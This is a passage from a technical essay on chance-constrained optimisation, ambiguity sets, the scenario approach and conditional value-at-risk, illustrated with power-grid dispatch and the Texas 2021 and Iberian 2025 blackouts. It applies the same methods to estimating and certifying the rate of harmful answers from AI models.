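P( flow − m ≥ t ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for t gives a margin of σ√((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 5%, the margin is 4.36 standard deviations, so the line can carry a mean flow of 56.4 MW. At ε = 1%, it is 9.95 standard deviations, which limits the mean flow to 0.5 MW.

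The margin is so large because it has to cover the worst case. For the 5% limit, this is a flow that equals 54.1 MW in 95% of cases and 100 MW in the rest, a pattern no wind farm follows. If the operator also assumes that the distribution has a single peak, a sharper inequality multiplies the right-hand side by 4/9 for margins above about 1.3 standard deviations. The table gives the largest mean flow that the 100 MW line can carry under each assumption.

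| What the operator assumes | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 83.6 MW | 76.7 MW | 52.5 MW |
| Laplace distribution | 83.7 MW | 72.3 MW | 7.2 MW |
| Mean, standard deviation and a single peak | 71.9 MW | 34.1 MW | none |
| Mean and standard deviation only | 56.4 MW | 0.5 MW | none |

When the allowed chance of overload is 5%, it makes almost no difference whether the flow is assumed to be normal or Laplace. When it is one in a million, the normal assumption allows seven times as much power, and a year of hourly data has only 8,760 values, too few to show which tail is right. Lowering the allowed chance therefore makes the result depend more on the assumed distribution, which also becomes harder to check against data.

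### Ambiguity sets

Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. An ambiguity set is a set of distributions, and the chance constraint must hold for every one of them. The designer must make the set large enough to contain the true distribution but small enough that a usable schedule still exists.

An operator can keep assuming a normal distribution but allow for errors in its mean and standard deviation. If the mean flow could be 3 MW higher than forecast and the standard deviation as high as 12 MW, the line can carry 100 − 3 − 2.326 × 12 = 69.1 MW under a 1% limit. Bienstock and colleagues developed a version of their method that protects against such errors at every wind farm, and showed that the problem stays convex. They also let the operator cap the total error assumed across all farms, because the forecasts are unlikely to be as wrong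 as possible everywhere at once.

Another kind of ambiguity set contains every distribution that is close to the recorded data. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into another. For example, moving 1% of the cases by 10 MW counts as 0.1 MW. An operator might want protection against any distribution within 0.1 MW of the data. The easiest way to create new overloads is to push up the cases just below the rating. Under a 5% limit, the highest 5% of flows must therefore lie an average of 0.1/0.05 = 2 MW below the rating, counting the gap as zero for any flow already above it. This requirement is modest, but under a limit of one in a million the average gap must be 100,000 MW, which is impossible unless the operator can rule out such movements on physical grounds.

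Ambiguity sets usually make schedules more expensive than necessary. Hou and Roald (2020) explain in *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* that the bounds derived from these sets are usually exact for only one distribution in the set, so for the others the true violation rate falls below ε. They instead tune the multiplier of σ using samples rather than an assumed distribution. They solve the problem with a trial value between zero and Cantelli's, count the violations in 10,000 sampled cases, and then raise or lower the multiplier until the violation rate matches ε.

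Sometimes no schedule meets the limits. In *Inverse Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) note that this is bound to happen when the uncertainty has long tails and the limits are strict enough. They therefore computed the strictest limits that a grid can meet. On a heavily loaded 14-node grid, making one line more reliable reduced the reliability that another line could reach. Wang and colleagues say that engineers usually set each limit separately by rule of thumb. Limits set this way can be impossible to meet together.

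There is less evidence of operational use than there is research. Hou and Roald mention sizing reserves as a practical use of chance constraints, and the EU's 99% rule for reserves is an example, but that rule uses historical records without an ambiguity set. Hou and Roald tested their scheduling method on a 24-node grid, and Wang and colleagues used grids of 14 and 39 nodes. These experiments show that the computations work, but not how the schedules would perform in a control room.

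### Texas, February 2021

Before the winter of 2020–21, the Texas grid operator ERCOT checked whether it could meet demand in bad conditions. It expected to have 82,513 MW of capacity. In its most extreme scenario, demand reached 67,208 MW, a level that actual demand had a 10% chance of exceeding. The scenario also had 13,953 MW of generation out of service, which ERCOT described as the 95th percentile of expected outages. That left 1,352 MW to spare.

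An arctic front reached Texas in February 2021. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry by FERC and NERC. (NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid.) Without power cuts, demand would have reached an estimated 76,819 MW. ERCOT's operators cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand to keep the rest of the grid running. At one point they had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the whole system. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, most from causes connected with the power cuts.

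The outages had a common cause, the cold, which froze equipment at power plants and gas wells. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half at its lowest point, just when homes needed more gas for heating, so many gas-fired plants ran short of fuel. Some power cuts then shut down gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply further. FERC and NERC attributed 44% of the generator failures across the affected region to freezing and 31% to fuel problems.

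Assuming independence would lead a planner to badly underestimate the risk here. If 160 plants of 500 MW each have a 10% chance of being out of service and fail independently, the average outage is 8,000 MW, with a standard deviation of about 1,900 MW. An outage of at least 34,000 MW, or 68 plants, is then almost 14 standard deviations above the average and has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. But if a cold spell raises every plant's chance of failure to 40%, the expected outage is 32,000 MW. Even if the planner had used Cantelli's inequality with a 1% limit, they would have prepared for only about 27,000 MW. The inequality holds for any distribution shape, but it requires the correct standard deviation, and this one was calculated by assuming that plants fail independently.

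ERCOT's assessment also based its figure for typical outages on an average of the three previous winters, although severe cold had already forced power cuts in the region in 2011. It varied the risks in separate scenarios, none of which combined extreme demand, plant outages and low wind. Together, these would have shown a shortfall of 3,927 MW. Even a correct 95th percentile does not indicate how large the outages are in the remaining 5% of cases.

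### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. An expert panel found that it was also the first caused by a cascade of excessive voltage, in *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Digital Substation reported that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

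Generators in southern and western Spain disconnected in three groups between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, and by 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The three groups came to about 2,000 MW. Continental Europe's fast reserves must be able to replace a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so a lack of reserve power did not start the collapse.

The generators had also been absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Absorbing it holds the voltage down, so when some generators disconnected, the voltage rose and triggered the protective switches of others. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal allowed only 420. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output and did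 not respond to the voltage. Operators had equipment that could absorb more, but they had to switch it on by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32. Automatic systems then cut off customers, which is the normal remedy for a shortage of power. This couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage, and it reduced the load on the lines, which tends to push the voltage up.

The scheduling model of Bienstock and colleagues could not have revealed this danger under any wind distribution, because its DC approximation holds every voltage fixed. They left out voltage problems deliberately because they arise only in conditions that are normally rare, and the 2014 presentation listed voltage fluctuations as future work. In Texas, the planners considered the right quantity, the amount of generation out of service, but badly underestimated its tail. In the Iberian case, voltage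 would have been missing from f, the function that defines a violation. An ambiguity set can guard against a wrong distribution for ξ, but it does not add quantities that f leaves out.

### From wind to prompts

A prompt has no mean or standard deviation, so the normal formula has no direct counterpart for an assistant. But the underlying problem is the same, because the probability of a violation still depends on the distribution of inputs.

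Usage logs give a developer a large sample of past prompts, but nobody has equations that predict what people will ask an assistant next month. Wind forecasters have records of past wind, but they can also calculate tomorrow's wind from today's air pressure and temperature, and they have physical reasons to think that distant gusts are unrelated. An assistant's inputs change as new users bring different questions, people write in more languages, and the developer connects it to new tools or lets it work through long tasks as an agent. Each of these changes causes distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used for testing and those the assistant receives in use.

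Such a shift can push the rate of harmful answers over a limit even if the model doesn't change. Suppose 95% of prompts are in English and 5% in Hindi, and the assistant gives a harmful answer to 0.5 in a million English prompts and 5 in a million Hindi ones. The overall rate is 0.725 in a million, which meets a limit of one in a million. If the assistant becomes popular in India and the Hindi share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 1.4 in a million. An assistant that answers a billion requests a year would then give 1,400 harmful answers instead of 725.

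Reweighting can correct the estimate if the developer knows the new shares. Each Hindi test prompt counts four times as much (20% divided by 5%), and each English one counts 0.84 times as much. The method needs no new tests, but it makes the estimate less precise. A test of 100 million prompts drawn from the old traffic would contain about 25 harmful answers in Hindi, and those 25 would determine 70% of the reweighted estimate. Reweighting also assumes that Hindi speakers keep asking the same kinds of questions. It cannot correct for a language or tool that was absent from the test, because there are no cases to reweight.

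A developer who can't predict each group's share of the prompts can instead require every group to meet the limit separately. If the rates for English and Hindi are both at most one in a million, so is the rate for any mixture of the two. In the example, the developer would have to improve the answers in Hindi before Hindi became popular. This approach requires much more testing. It takes about three million harmless answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million. Fifty languages and 20 topics make a thousand groups, which would need about three billion test answers, as many as the assistant gives its users in three years. A group's rate can also rise if the prompts within it change. For instance, if the groups are defined only by language, Hindi speakers might turn from homework to medical questions.

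Ambiguity sets can cover shifts that don't follow such categories, but the result depends heavily on the choice of set. If the developer assumes that no kind of prompt will become more than five times as common, the violation rate can rise at most fivefold, so holding it to 0.2 in a million on the old traffic keeps it within the limit of one in a million. But this set excludes completely new kinds of prompts, because their old frequency was zero. If the developer instead allows any 1% of the traffic to change into something else, the set includes new prompts, but all of them might produce harmful answers, which is what attackers try to achieve. The violation probability could then rise by one percentage point, 10,000 times the limit.

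A Wasserstein distance seems to offer a compromise, since it would allow new prompts but keep them close to familiar ones. This requires a way to measure the distance between individual prompts. The distance between two flows on a power line is measured in megawatts and relates directly to the overload, but prompts have no such natural unit. Counting changed words doesn't work, because a question about the safe dose of a drug differs by one word from a question about the lethal dose, while the same question in English and Hindi may have no words in common. Developers can also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. But two prompts on the same topic can still have very different chances of producing a harmful answer.

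A useful distance would have to restrict how quickly that chance can change. If the chance changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the traffic by an average of d units changes the violation probability by at most L × d. For a limit of one in a million, L × d would have to be below one in a million. To establish L, the developer would need to know how the assistant behaves on untested prompts, and the distance was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

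The size of the set is also hard to choose. A developer can measure how much the traffic changed from one month to the next and allow for somewhat more. That is reasonable for gradual changes, but ordinary months are a poor guide to how traffic will change when a new tool launches, just as three mild winters were a poor guide to the Texas freeze.

New tools can also change what counts as a violation. If an assistant can delete files or send emails, it can do harm that a judge reading only its final answer will miss. Reweighting old test prompts can't correct this, just as a better wind forecast couldn't have added voltage to the scheduling model. The developer has to extend f to cover the assistant's actions and collect new tests in which the assistant uses the new tools.

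## The scenario approach

An operator who doesn't trust an assumed distribution can work directly from data. In the scenario approach, the operator draws N scenarios, such as N recorded wind errors, and finds the cheapest schedule that stays within every limit in all of them. A theorem then bounds the probability that this schedule will break a limit in a new scenario. The problem to solve contains no probabilities:

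minimize cᵀx over x in X, subject to f(x, ξ₁) ≤ 0, f(x, ξ₂) ≤ 0, …, f(x, ξ_N) ≤ 0.

Suppose the operator wants to schedule as much flow as possible on the line rated at 100 MW. Each scenario is a past deviation of the flow from its mean. If the largest of 270 recorded deviations is 28 MW, the operator schedules a mean flow of 72 MW. The next deviation overloads the line only if it is larger than all 270 recorded ones. It is equally likely to have any rank among the 271, so the chance of an overload is 1 in 271, or about 0.4%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

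### Support scenarios and the theorem

Of the 270 scenarios, only the one with the largest deviation affects the schedule. A support scenario is one whose removal would change the solution. With two decision variables, the best design typically lies at a corner where two limits meet, so up to two scenarios determine it. Calafiore and Campi proved in 2005 that a convex problem with n decision variables has at most n support scenarios, however many scenarios the designer draws.

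The design can violate its constraints in a new scenario only if that scenario would have been a support scenario had the designer included it. At most n of the N + 1 scenarios can be support scenarios, and the new one is no more likely than any other to be among them. The violation probability, averaged over all the samples the designer might have drawn, is therefore at most n/(N + 1). With ten decision variables and 953 scenarios, this bound is about 1%.

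An average is not yet a certificate, because an unlucky sample can produce a much worse design. Campi and Garatti bounded the chance of this in 2008. Their theorem, as Geng and Xie present it, has three main conditions:

- The scenarios are independent draws from one distribution, which the designer need not know.
- The set X is convex, and so is the set of designs that are acceptable in any given scenario.
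- The scenario problem always has exactly one best solution.

If x* is that solution, then

P( V(x*) > ε ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to n − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than n heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. If the designer chooses N large enough to bring it down to β, the design meets the violation limit with confidence 1 − β. The bound can't be improved for problems that always have exactly n support scenarios.

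A simpler formula gives a slightly larger N that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n).

For ten decision variables, a violation limit of 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 scenarios. The coin-toss condition itself requires only 643. Extra confidence requires relatively few more scenarios, since reducing β a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, raises the number from 953 to only 1,229. Adding decision variables or tightening the limit raises it far more, as the table shows for β = 10⁻⁶.

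| Decision variables | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 953 | 4,764 | 48 million |
| 100 | 4,553 | 22,764 | 228 million |
| 1,000 | 40,553 | 202,764 | 2 billion |

The single line has one decision variable, so the coin-toss condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. At ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, this requires the 270 scenarios used above. If the flow is normally distributed, the largest of 270 deviations averages about 28 MW. The operator could then schedule about 72 MW, which is less than the 83.6 MW possible if the distribution were known, but well above the 56.4 MW that Cantelli's inequality allows. Lowering ε to one in a million with the same β would require 13.8 million scenarios, or almost 1,600 years of hourly readings.

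Even hourly readings may not be independent draws, because one windy hour usually follows another. This means 270 consecutive readings could come from a few weather systems and contain much less information than the theorem assumes. The requirement of a single distribution is just as important, since more data from mild winters would not have prepared Texas for the 2021 freeze. The design can also change the distribution, for example when customers respond to an operator's prices. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies such cases, but its guarantee for a sampled design assumes that the distribution stays fixed while the designer optimizes.

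### Less cautious designs

Satisfying every scenario gives the most extreme ones a lot of influence. A designer can discard R of them and solve the problem with the rest, as long as the final design violates each discarded scenario. The condition on N becomes

C(R + n − 1, R) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to R + n − 1.

The sum now has more terms because the design has R known violations. The factor in front accounts for the designer choosing which scenarios to discard after seeing them all.

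With 1,000 scenarios for the single line, the operator can discard the 20 largest deviations and still certify a 5% limit at β = 10⁻⁶. The 21st largest deviation sets the schedule. If the flow is normally distributed, this deviation is typically about 20 MW, so the line can carry about 80 MW. If the operator kept all 1,000 scenarios, the largest deviation would typically be about 32 MW and the line could carry only about 68 MW. More data therefore makes the schedule more cautious if the operator keeps every scenario, but less cautious if the operator uses it to discard some.

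Another refinement is to solve the problem first and then count the support scenarios. If there are k of them, the violation probability is at most 1 − t with confidence 1 − β, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(β/(N + 1)) Σ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from i = k to N.

In the example with 953 scenarios and ten decision variables, a design with three support scenarios has a bound of 2.6% instead of 5%. But the designer can't know in advance how many scenarios will be enough. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) therefore counts the support scenarios after each solution and draws new scenarios until the bound is low enough.

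Power grid problems often have few support scenarios. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Accelerating Chance-constrained SCED via Scenario Compression*, cite a dispatch problem with 864 decision variables but only three to five support scenarios. The simple formula would require about 58,000 scenarios for that problem, given a limit of 3% and β = 0.001. Zhang and Xie themselves scheduled a synthetic 2,000-node model of the Texas grid using 500 scenarios drawn from past forecast errors in similar weather. Two of the 500 were support scenarios, which gave a bound of 3.0% with 99.9% confidence.

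In *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, Picallo and Dörfler (2019) combine the two refinements by solving the problem, counting the support scenarios, and discarding as many scenarios as the limit permits. They tried this on a 123-node local grid with uncertain household demand, aiming to keep voltages within limits at least 95% of the time. The grid could take in 1–2% more renewable power than with the basic scenario approach. A schedule based on perfect knowledge of the voltages took in 10–15% more, so the method recovered only a small part of the renewable power lost to caution.

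### Results in dispatch and control

Ming, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Scenario-based Economic Dispatch with Uncertain Demand Response*, compared the theorem's guarantee with results on fresh data. Some customers agree to use less power in return for payment, but an operator can't be sure how much they will cut. Ming and colleagues scheduled a 118-node grid with two groups of such customers, using 1,600 scenarios, and then tested the schedules on another 1,600. An ordinary schedule, which assumed that customers would cut exactly what they had agreed to, left the grid short of power in 51.6% of the test cases.

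After the researchers discarded the 20% of scenarios with the largest deviations, the schedule fell short in 2.9% of the test cases. With 54 generators, two customer groups and β = 10⁻⁵, the discarding formula guarantees only that this rate is at most about 45%. The measured rate was low partly because the schedule used less than 1% of the reductions on offer and so avoided almost all the uncertainty. When they discarded half the scenarios, the schedule used 94% of the reductions and fell short 17.3% of the time, against a guaranteed limit of about 77%. It also cost 1.7% more, so discarding more scenarios was not worthwhile here.

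Guarantees this loose are common. Geng and Xie report that scenario-based schedules in the literature usually have violation probabilities far below ε, mainly because researchers use the number of decision variables in place of the much smaller number of support scenarios. In their comparison on a 24-node grid, they designed schedules from 2,048 samples and tested them on 10,000 new samples. Every method met its limit, but methods that protect against all disturbances in a fixed set were typically 10 to 100 times more conservative than the others, including the scenario approach.

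In control design, the required number of scenarios can be too large to use. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, built a controller for a simulated Boeing 747 that predicts the aircraft's speed and climb rate from recorded data. Ten times a second, it chooses elevator and throttle settings that keep both within their limits. The scenarios are the controller's past prediction errors. The problem has 961 decision variables, so a limit of 10% with β = 10⁻⁶ requires 19,497 scenarios.

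The controller used 50 scenarios. When it flew the simulated aircraft at the edge of its limits for 200 steps, it had no violations, compared with 82 for a version without scenarios. This is good evidence that even a few scenarios help, but it doesn't test the 10% guarantee, because the theorem doesn't cover a problem with 50 scenarios and 961 variables. In another run, the sensor noise changed partway through and a steady wind set in. The controller now used 25 scenarios and replaced old errors with new ones, and it had 11 violations against 97. The theorem doesn't apply to that run either, because the errors no longer came from a single distribution.

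### Problems that are not convex

Many engineering decisions are not convex. A generator is either on or off, but a blend of two acceptable plans may require it to be half on. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) deals with such decisions and points out that the theorem's proof uses convexity only to cap the number of support scenarios at n. If a designer can find another cap, the rest of the proof still works.

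Without convexity, there may be no useful cap on the number of support scenarios. Suppose a designer wants the lowest safe setting of a dial, and each scenario rules out one range of settings. The first rules out 0 to 1, the second rules out 1 to 2, and so on. With 50 such scenarios, the lowest safe setting is 50. Removing any one of them allows a lower setting, so all 50 are support scenarios even though the problem has only one decision variable.

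Campi, Garatti and Ramponi extended the after-the-fact bound to non-convex problems in 2018. The designer looks for a small group of scenarios that would lead to the same design on its own, instead of counting support scenarios. The smaller this group is compared with N, the lower the bound. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that finding the smallest group can be a very hard combinatorial problem. Any such group gives a valid bound, but finding one may mean removing scenarios one at a time and re-solving the whole problem each time. The design also doesn't have to be the best possible one. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies an after-the-fact bound to controllers that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them.

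### Training a model with billions of weights

To apply the scenario approach to training, a developer would treat the model's weights as the decision x. Each scenario would be a prompt and the random numbers used to sample the answer. For a model with eight billion weights and a violation limit of 1%, the simple formula requires about 1.6 trillion scenarios. An assistant that answers a billion prompts a year would take 1,600 years to receive that many prompts. With a limit of one in a million, the formula requires about 16 quadrillion scenarios.

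Even with enough prompts, the theorem would not apply, because the problem isn't convex. If two models both answer a prompt harmlessly, a model with the average of their weights may not. Training also stops at one of many reasonably good models, depending on the random seed and the order of the training data, rather than finding a single best model that satisfies every scenario.

The obstacle disappears if the developer freezes the model and chooses only one number. Suppose a filter gives each answer a danger score, and the assistant withholds answers that score at or above a threshold. The developer draws prompts, has a judge label the answers, and sets the highest threshold that would withhold every harmful one. This is a convex problem with one decision variable, like the single power line. At β = 10⁻⁶, 1,375 scenarios are enough to certify that harmful answers will get past the filter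 on at most 1% of requests. A limit of one in a million again takes 13.8 million scenarios. However, if one harmful answer in the sample has a very low score, the assistant must withhold many harmless answers too. Retraining even a small part of the model brings the obstacle back, since ten million adjustable weights would require two billion scenarios for a 1% limit.

After-the-fact bounds don't depend on the number of weights, but they are useless for ordinary training. Every training prompt changes the weights slightly, so no smaller group of prompts would produce exactly the same model. A developer could get around this with a procedure that ignores prompts the model already handles well:

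1. Draw a million prompts and start from a model trained without them.
2. Find a prompt that gets a harmful answer and add it to a training set.
3. Retrain from the same starting model and random seed, using only that set.
4. Repeat until the model answers all million prompts harmlessly.

If the final training set has 1,000 prompts, those 1,000 are enough to reproduce the model. A union bound over every possible set of prompts then shows, with β = 10⁻⁶, that the violation probability is at most 0.8%. This bound holds even if the problem is not convex and the model has many weights. Zhang and Xie use a similar theorem for wind, where the bound depends on how many scenarios remain after they compress the sample. But the developer may have to retrain the model many times, and it may still fail on some of the million prompts. Lowering the bound to one in a million with the same 1,000 training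 prompts would take a sample of about 18 billion prompts, or 18 years of the assistant's traffic.

Another kind of compression bound uses the size of the file that describes the trained model. A file of b bits can describe at most 2ᵇ different models. By the union bound, the chance that any unsafe one passes N scenarios without a violation is at most 2ᵇ(1 − ε)ᴺ. The developer therefore needs about (0.69b + ln(1/β))/ε scenarios. For a 1% limit, a model with eight billion 16-bit weights would require about 9 trillion scenarios, more than under the simple formula. But if the developer starts from a model trained on other data and can store the changes in one megabyte, 555 million scenarios are enough. If the changes fit in ten kilobytes, 5.5 million are enough.

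PAC-Bayes bounds refine this idea by using two probability distributions over the weights, one that the developer chooses before seeing the scenarios and one that training produces. The bound depends on how far apart the two distributions are, rather than on the number of weights or the size of a file, so it can be much tighter when many weights could vary without affecting the answers. The standard version limits only the average violation probability of models drawn at random from the second distribution. It doesn't directly cover a single model with fixed weights, which is what developers normally release.

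These bounds make a limit of about 1% conceivable for a lightly retrained model, but not a limit of one in a million. They also allow certification without separate test data, which a language-model developer may not need. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026) describes this as the method's distinctive feature. It is valuable in fields such as medicine and spaceflight, where, as Geng and Xie note, a single data point can take months or cost a fortune. Prompts are cheap, so a developer can set some aside and test the finished model on them, in which case the number of weights doesn't matter. In control engineering, *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) likewise uses one set of scenarios to design a controller and a separate set to validate it.

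## Conditional value-at-risk

A line that overloads in 1% of cases meets a 1% violation limit whether its overloads average 1 MW or 80 MW. To account for the size of overloads, an operator can limit the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. A loss is any quantity for which larger is worse, such as the flow on a line or the harm from an answer.

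Value-at-risk is the loss at the edge of that worst fraction, more exactly the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε. Suppose an operator schedules a mean flow of 80 MW on the line rated at 100 MW, and the flow is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 MW. At ε = 5%, the value-at-risk is 96.4 MW, because the flow exceeds that level in 5% of cases. The CVaR is the average flow in those cases, 100.6 MW. Geng and Xie point out that a chance constraint is a limit on value-at-risk. The line overloads at most 5% of the time exactly when its value-at-risk is at most 100 MW.

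The two measures can differ much more for a language model. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers for harm, giving 990 of them a 0, nine a 1 and one a 100. If any score above 0 is a violation, the violation rate is 1%. If the last answer had scored 1 instead of 100, the violation rate would still be 1%, but the average harm of the worst 1% (ten answers) would fall from 10.9 to 1.

### The formula

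Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to compute CVaR without finding the value-at-risk first:

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/ε) E[ (f(x, ξ) − t)₊ ] }.

Here f(x, ξ) is the loss from design x when the uncertain quantities equal ξ, and t is a trial value for the loss at the edge of the worst fraction ε. The plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero, so (f − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t. E averages this excess over all cases, and dividing by ε turns the result into an average over the worst fraction alone. As t rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate P(f > t)/ε. These changes cancel when the loss exceeds t with probability ε, which happens when t is the value-at-risk.

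In the example with 1,000 answers, setting t = 1 leaves only one answer with an excess, which is 99. The average excess is 0.099, dividing by 1% gives 9.9, and adding t gives 10.9. Setting t = 2 gives 11.8, which is worse. Every t between 0 and 1 gives 10.9, and the value-at-risk is the lowest such t, which is 0. The 1999 paper assumed that losses vary smoothly, without gaps like the one between 0 and 1. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to finite lists of outcomes like this one.

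### A stricter limit that is easier to meet by computer

The average of the worst cases can't be smaller than the mildest of them, so CVaR is never below value-at-risk. An operator who keeps the CVaR of the flow at or below 100 MW therefore also satisfies the chance constraint, but leaves more of the line's capacity unused. For a normally distributed flow and ε = 5%, CVaR lies 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the mean flow can be at most 79.4 MW, compared with 83.6 MW under the chance constraint. The line then overloads in about 2% of cases.

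A CVaR limit also accounts for fat tails that a chance constraint can miss. If the flow follows a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the chance constraint allows a mean flow of 83.7 MW, almost the same as before, but the CVaR limit allows only 76.6 MW because the overloads are larger. However, the CVaR limit doesn't cap any single overload, because it constrains only the average of the worst 5% of flows. At a mean of 79.4 MW, those flows start at 95.8 MW, and the ones below the rating offset the ones above it.

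The main attraction of CVaR is its convexity. In the earlier example of two islands, each 10 MW short on a different 1% of days, a 1% violation limit ruled out splitting 10 MW of backup evenly between them, even though the split halves the size of every shortage. The CVaR of the shortage at ε = 1% is 10 MW if all the backup is on one island and 5 MW if the operator splits it. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR is convex in the design whenever the loss is convex in the design for each outcome, so the CVaR of a weighted average of two designs is never above the same weighted average of their CVaRs.

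Value-at-risk lacks this property. With no backup, each island's value-at-risk is 0, but for the two islands together it is 10 MW.

A designer working from data replaces E with an average over N scenarios and adds a variable for each scenario's excess over t. If the loss is linear in the design, the result is a linear program, which computers routinely solve even with many thousands of variables. The designer no longer has to choose which cases to leave uncovered. But an average over too few scenarios can underestimate CVaR, and the design may then break the chance constraint. Geng and Xie wrote in 2019 that the exact number of scenarios needed to prevent this was unknown.

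CVaR is also the least cautious of a family of approximations that Nemirovski and Shapiro studied, which bound the violation probability from above using a function ψ (psi). This function must be convex, nonnegative and nondecreasing, equal to 1 at zero and greater than 1 above zero. Let f be the flow minus the rating, so that a positive f is an overload. Then for any positive scale s, ψ(f/s) is more than 1 in every overload, so its average is at least the probability of an overload. The lower ψ is, the tighter the bound. A convex function never falls below its tangent at zero, and ψ is never negative, so the lowest choice is (1 + z)₊, apart from a change of scale. With the best s, this choice gives exactly the CVaR limit. The exponential function is another valid ψ and is often easier to compute, but it would allow the line only 75.5 MW. Methods outside this family can do better than CVaR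 in special cases, as the exact formula for a normal flow does.

### Power dispatch and banking

*Stochastic Optimal Power Flow Based on Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) applies CVaR to line overloads and combines it with an ambiguity set around recorded wind errors. Schedules that guarded against the whole set had smaller overloads at every level of risk aversion tested, but greater caution raised operating costs. *Data-based Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimal Power Flow, Part II* (2018) finds the same trade-off and warns that existing methods may badly underestimate risk when wind errors aren't normally distributed.

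Roald and colleagues measured the cost of two limits closely related to CVaR. The linear one caps the average overload, counting cases without an overload as zero. This average is the expectation in the CVaR formula with t fixed at the line's rating. The quadratic one squares each overload before averaging, so large overloads count for much more. On a standard test grid with two wind farms, the ordinary chance-constrained schedule cost $16,546, the linear version $16,547 and the quadratic version $16,562, which is 0.1% more than the ordinary schedule.

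The researchers then drew 10,000 wind outcomes and examined the three busiest lines. Under the ordinary schedule, each line overloaded in about 10% of cases, as its limit allowed. The linear version produced more overloads on two of the lines and fewer on the third. On the one line that had overloads above 5 MW, both new versions made large overloads rarer, and the quadratic version almost eliminated them. So on this grid the operator could avoid severe overloads at almost no extra cost. But the test drew wind from the same normal distribution that the schedules assumed, so it provides little evidence about fat tails.

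Banks have also moved toward CVaR. In 1999, Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote that value-at-risk was very popular and that CVaR had not become a standard in finance. The 2019 version of Basel III, the international capital rules for banks, adopted CVaR under the name expected shortfall, according to the tutorial *CVaR Portfolio Optimisation*. Value-at-risk can miss large but unlikely losses. For example, a bank that collects fees for insuring others against a market crash might have a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion. Ignoring the fees, at ε = 1% its value-at-risk is zero and its CVaR is $900 million.

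### Certifying the worst answers

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, certify a CVaR limit for a language model without retraining it. The loss is a human rating of how toxic an answer is, from 0 to 1. People can't rate every answer before a user sees it, so an automatic scorer filters the answers instead. The developer sets the filter as follows:

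1. Sample several answers to each test prompt and obtain a human rating and an automatic score for each answer.
2. For each possible threshold, keep the answers that score below it and record the worst human rating among them. If no answer remains, the assistant declines to respond, which counts as 0.
3. Estimate the CVaR of the recorded ratings across prompts, and add 1.645 standard errors to get an upper bound with 95% confidence.
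4. Choose the highest threshold for which the upper bound meets the target, both there and at every lower threshold.

In use, the assistant samples answers until one passes the filter. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer often disagrees with people, but the threshold then has to be lower, so the assistant discards more answers.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 prompts, using 60% to set the threshold and the rest to check it. The method kept the average toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of cases below targets between 0.15 and 0.35. However, they used a second classifier in place of human raters. The 95% confidence is approximate for a finite number of prompts and holds only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

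Bounds that hold for any sample size are more conservative. With 6,000 prompts, the simplest one sets the top 1.75% of cases to the highest possible score. If that score is 1, these cases alone contribute 0.175 to the average of the worst 10%.

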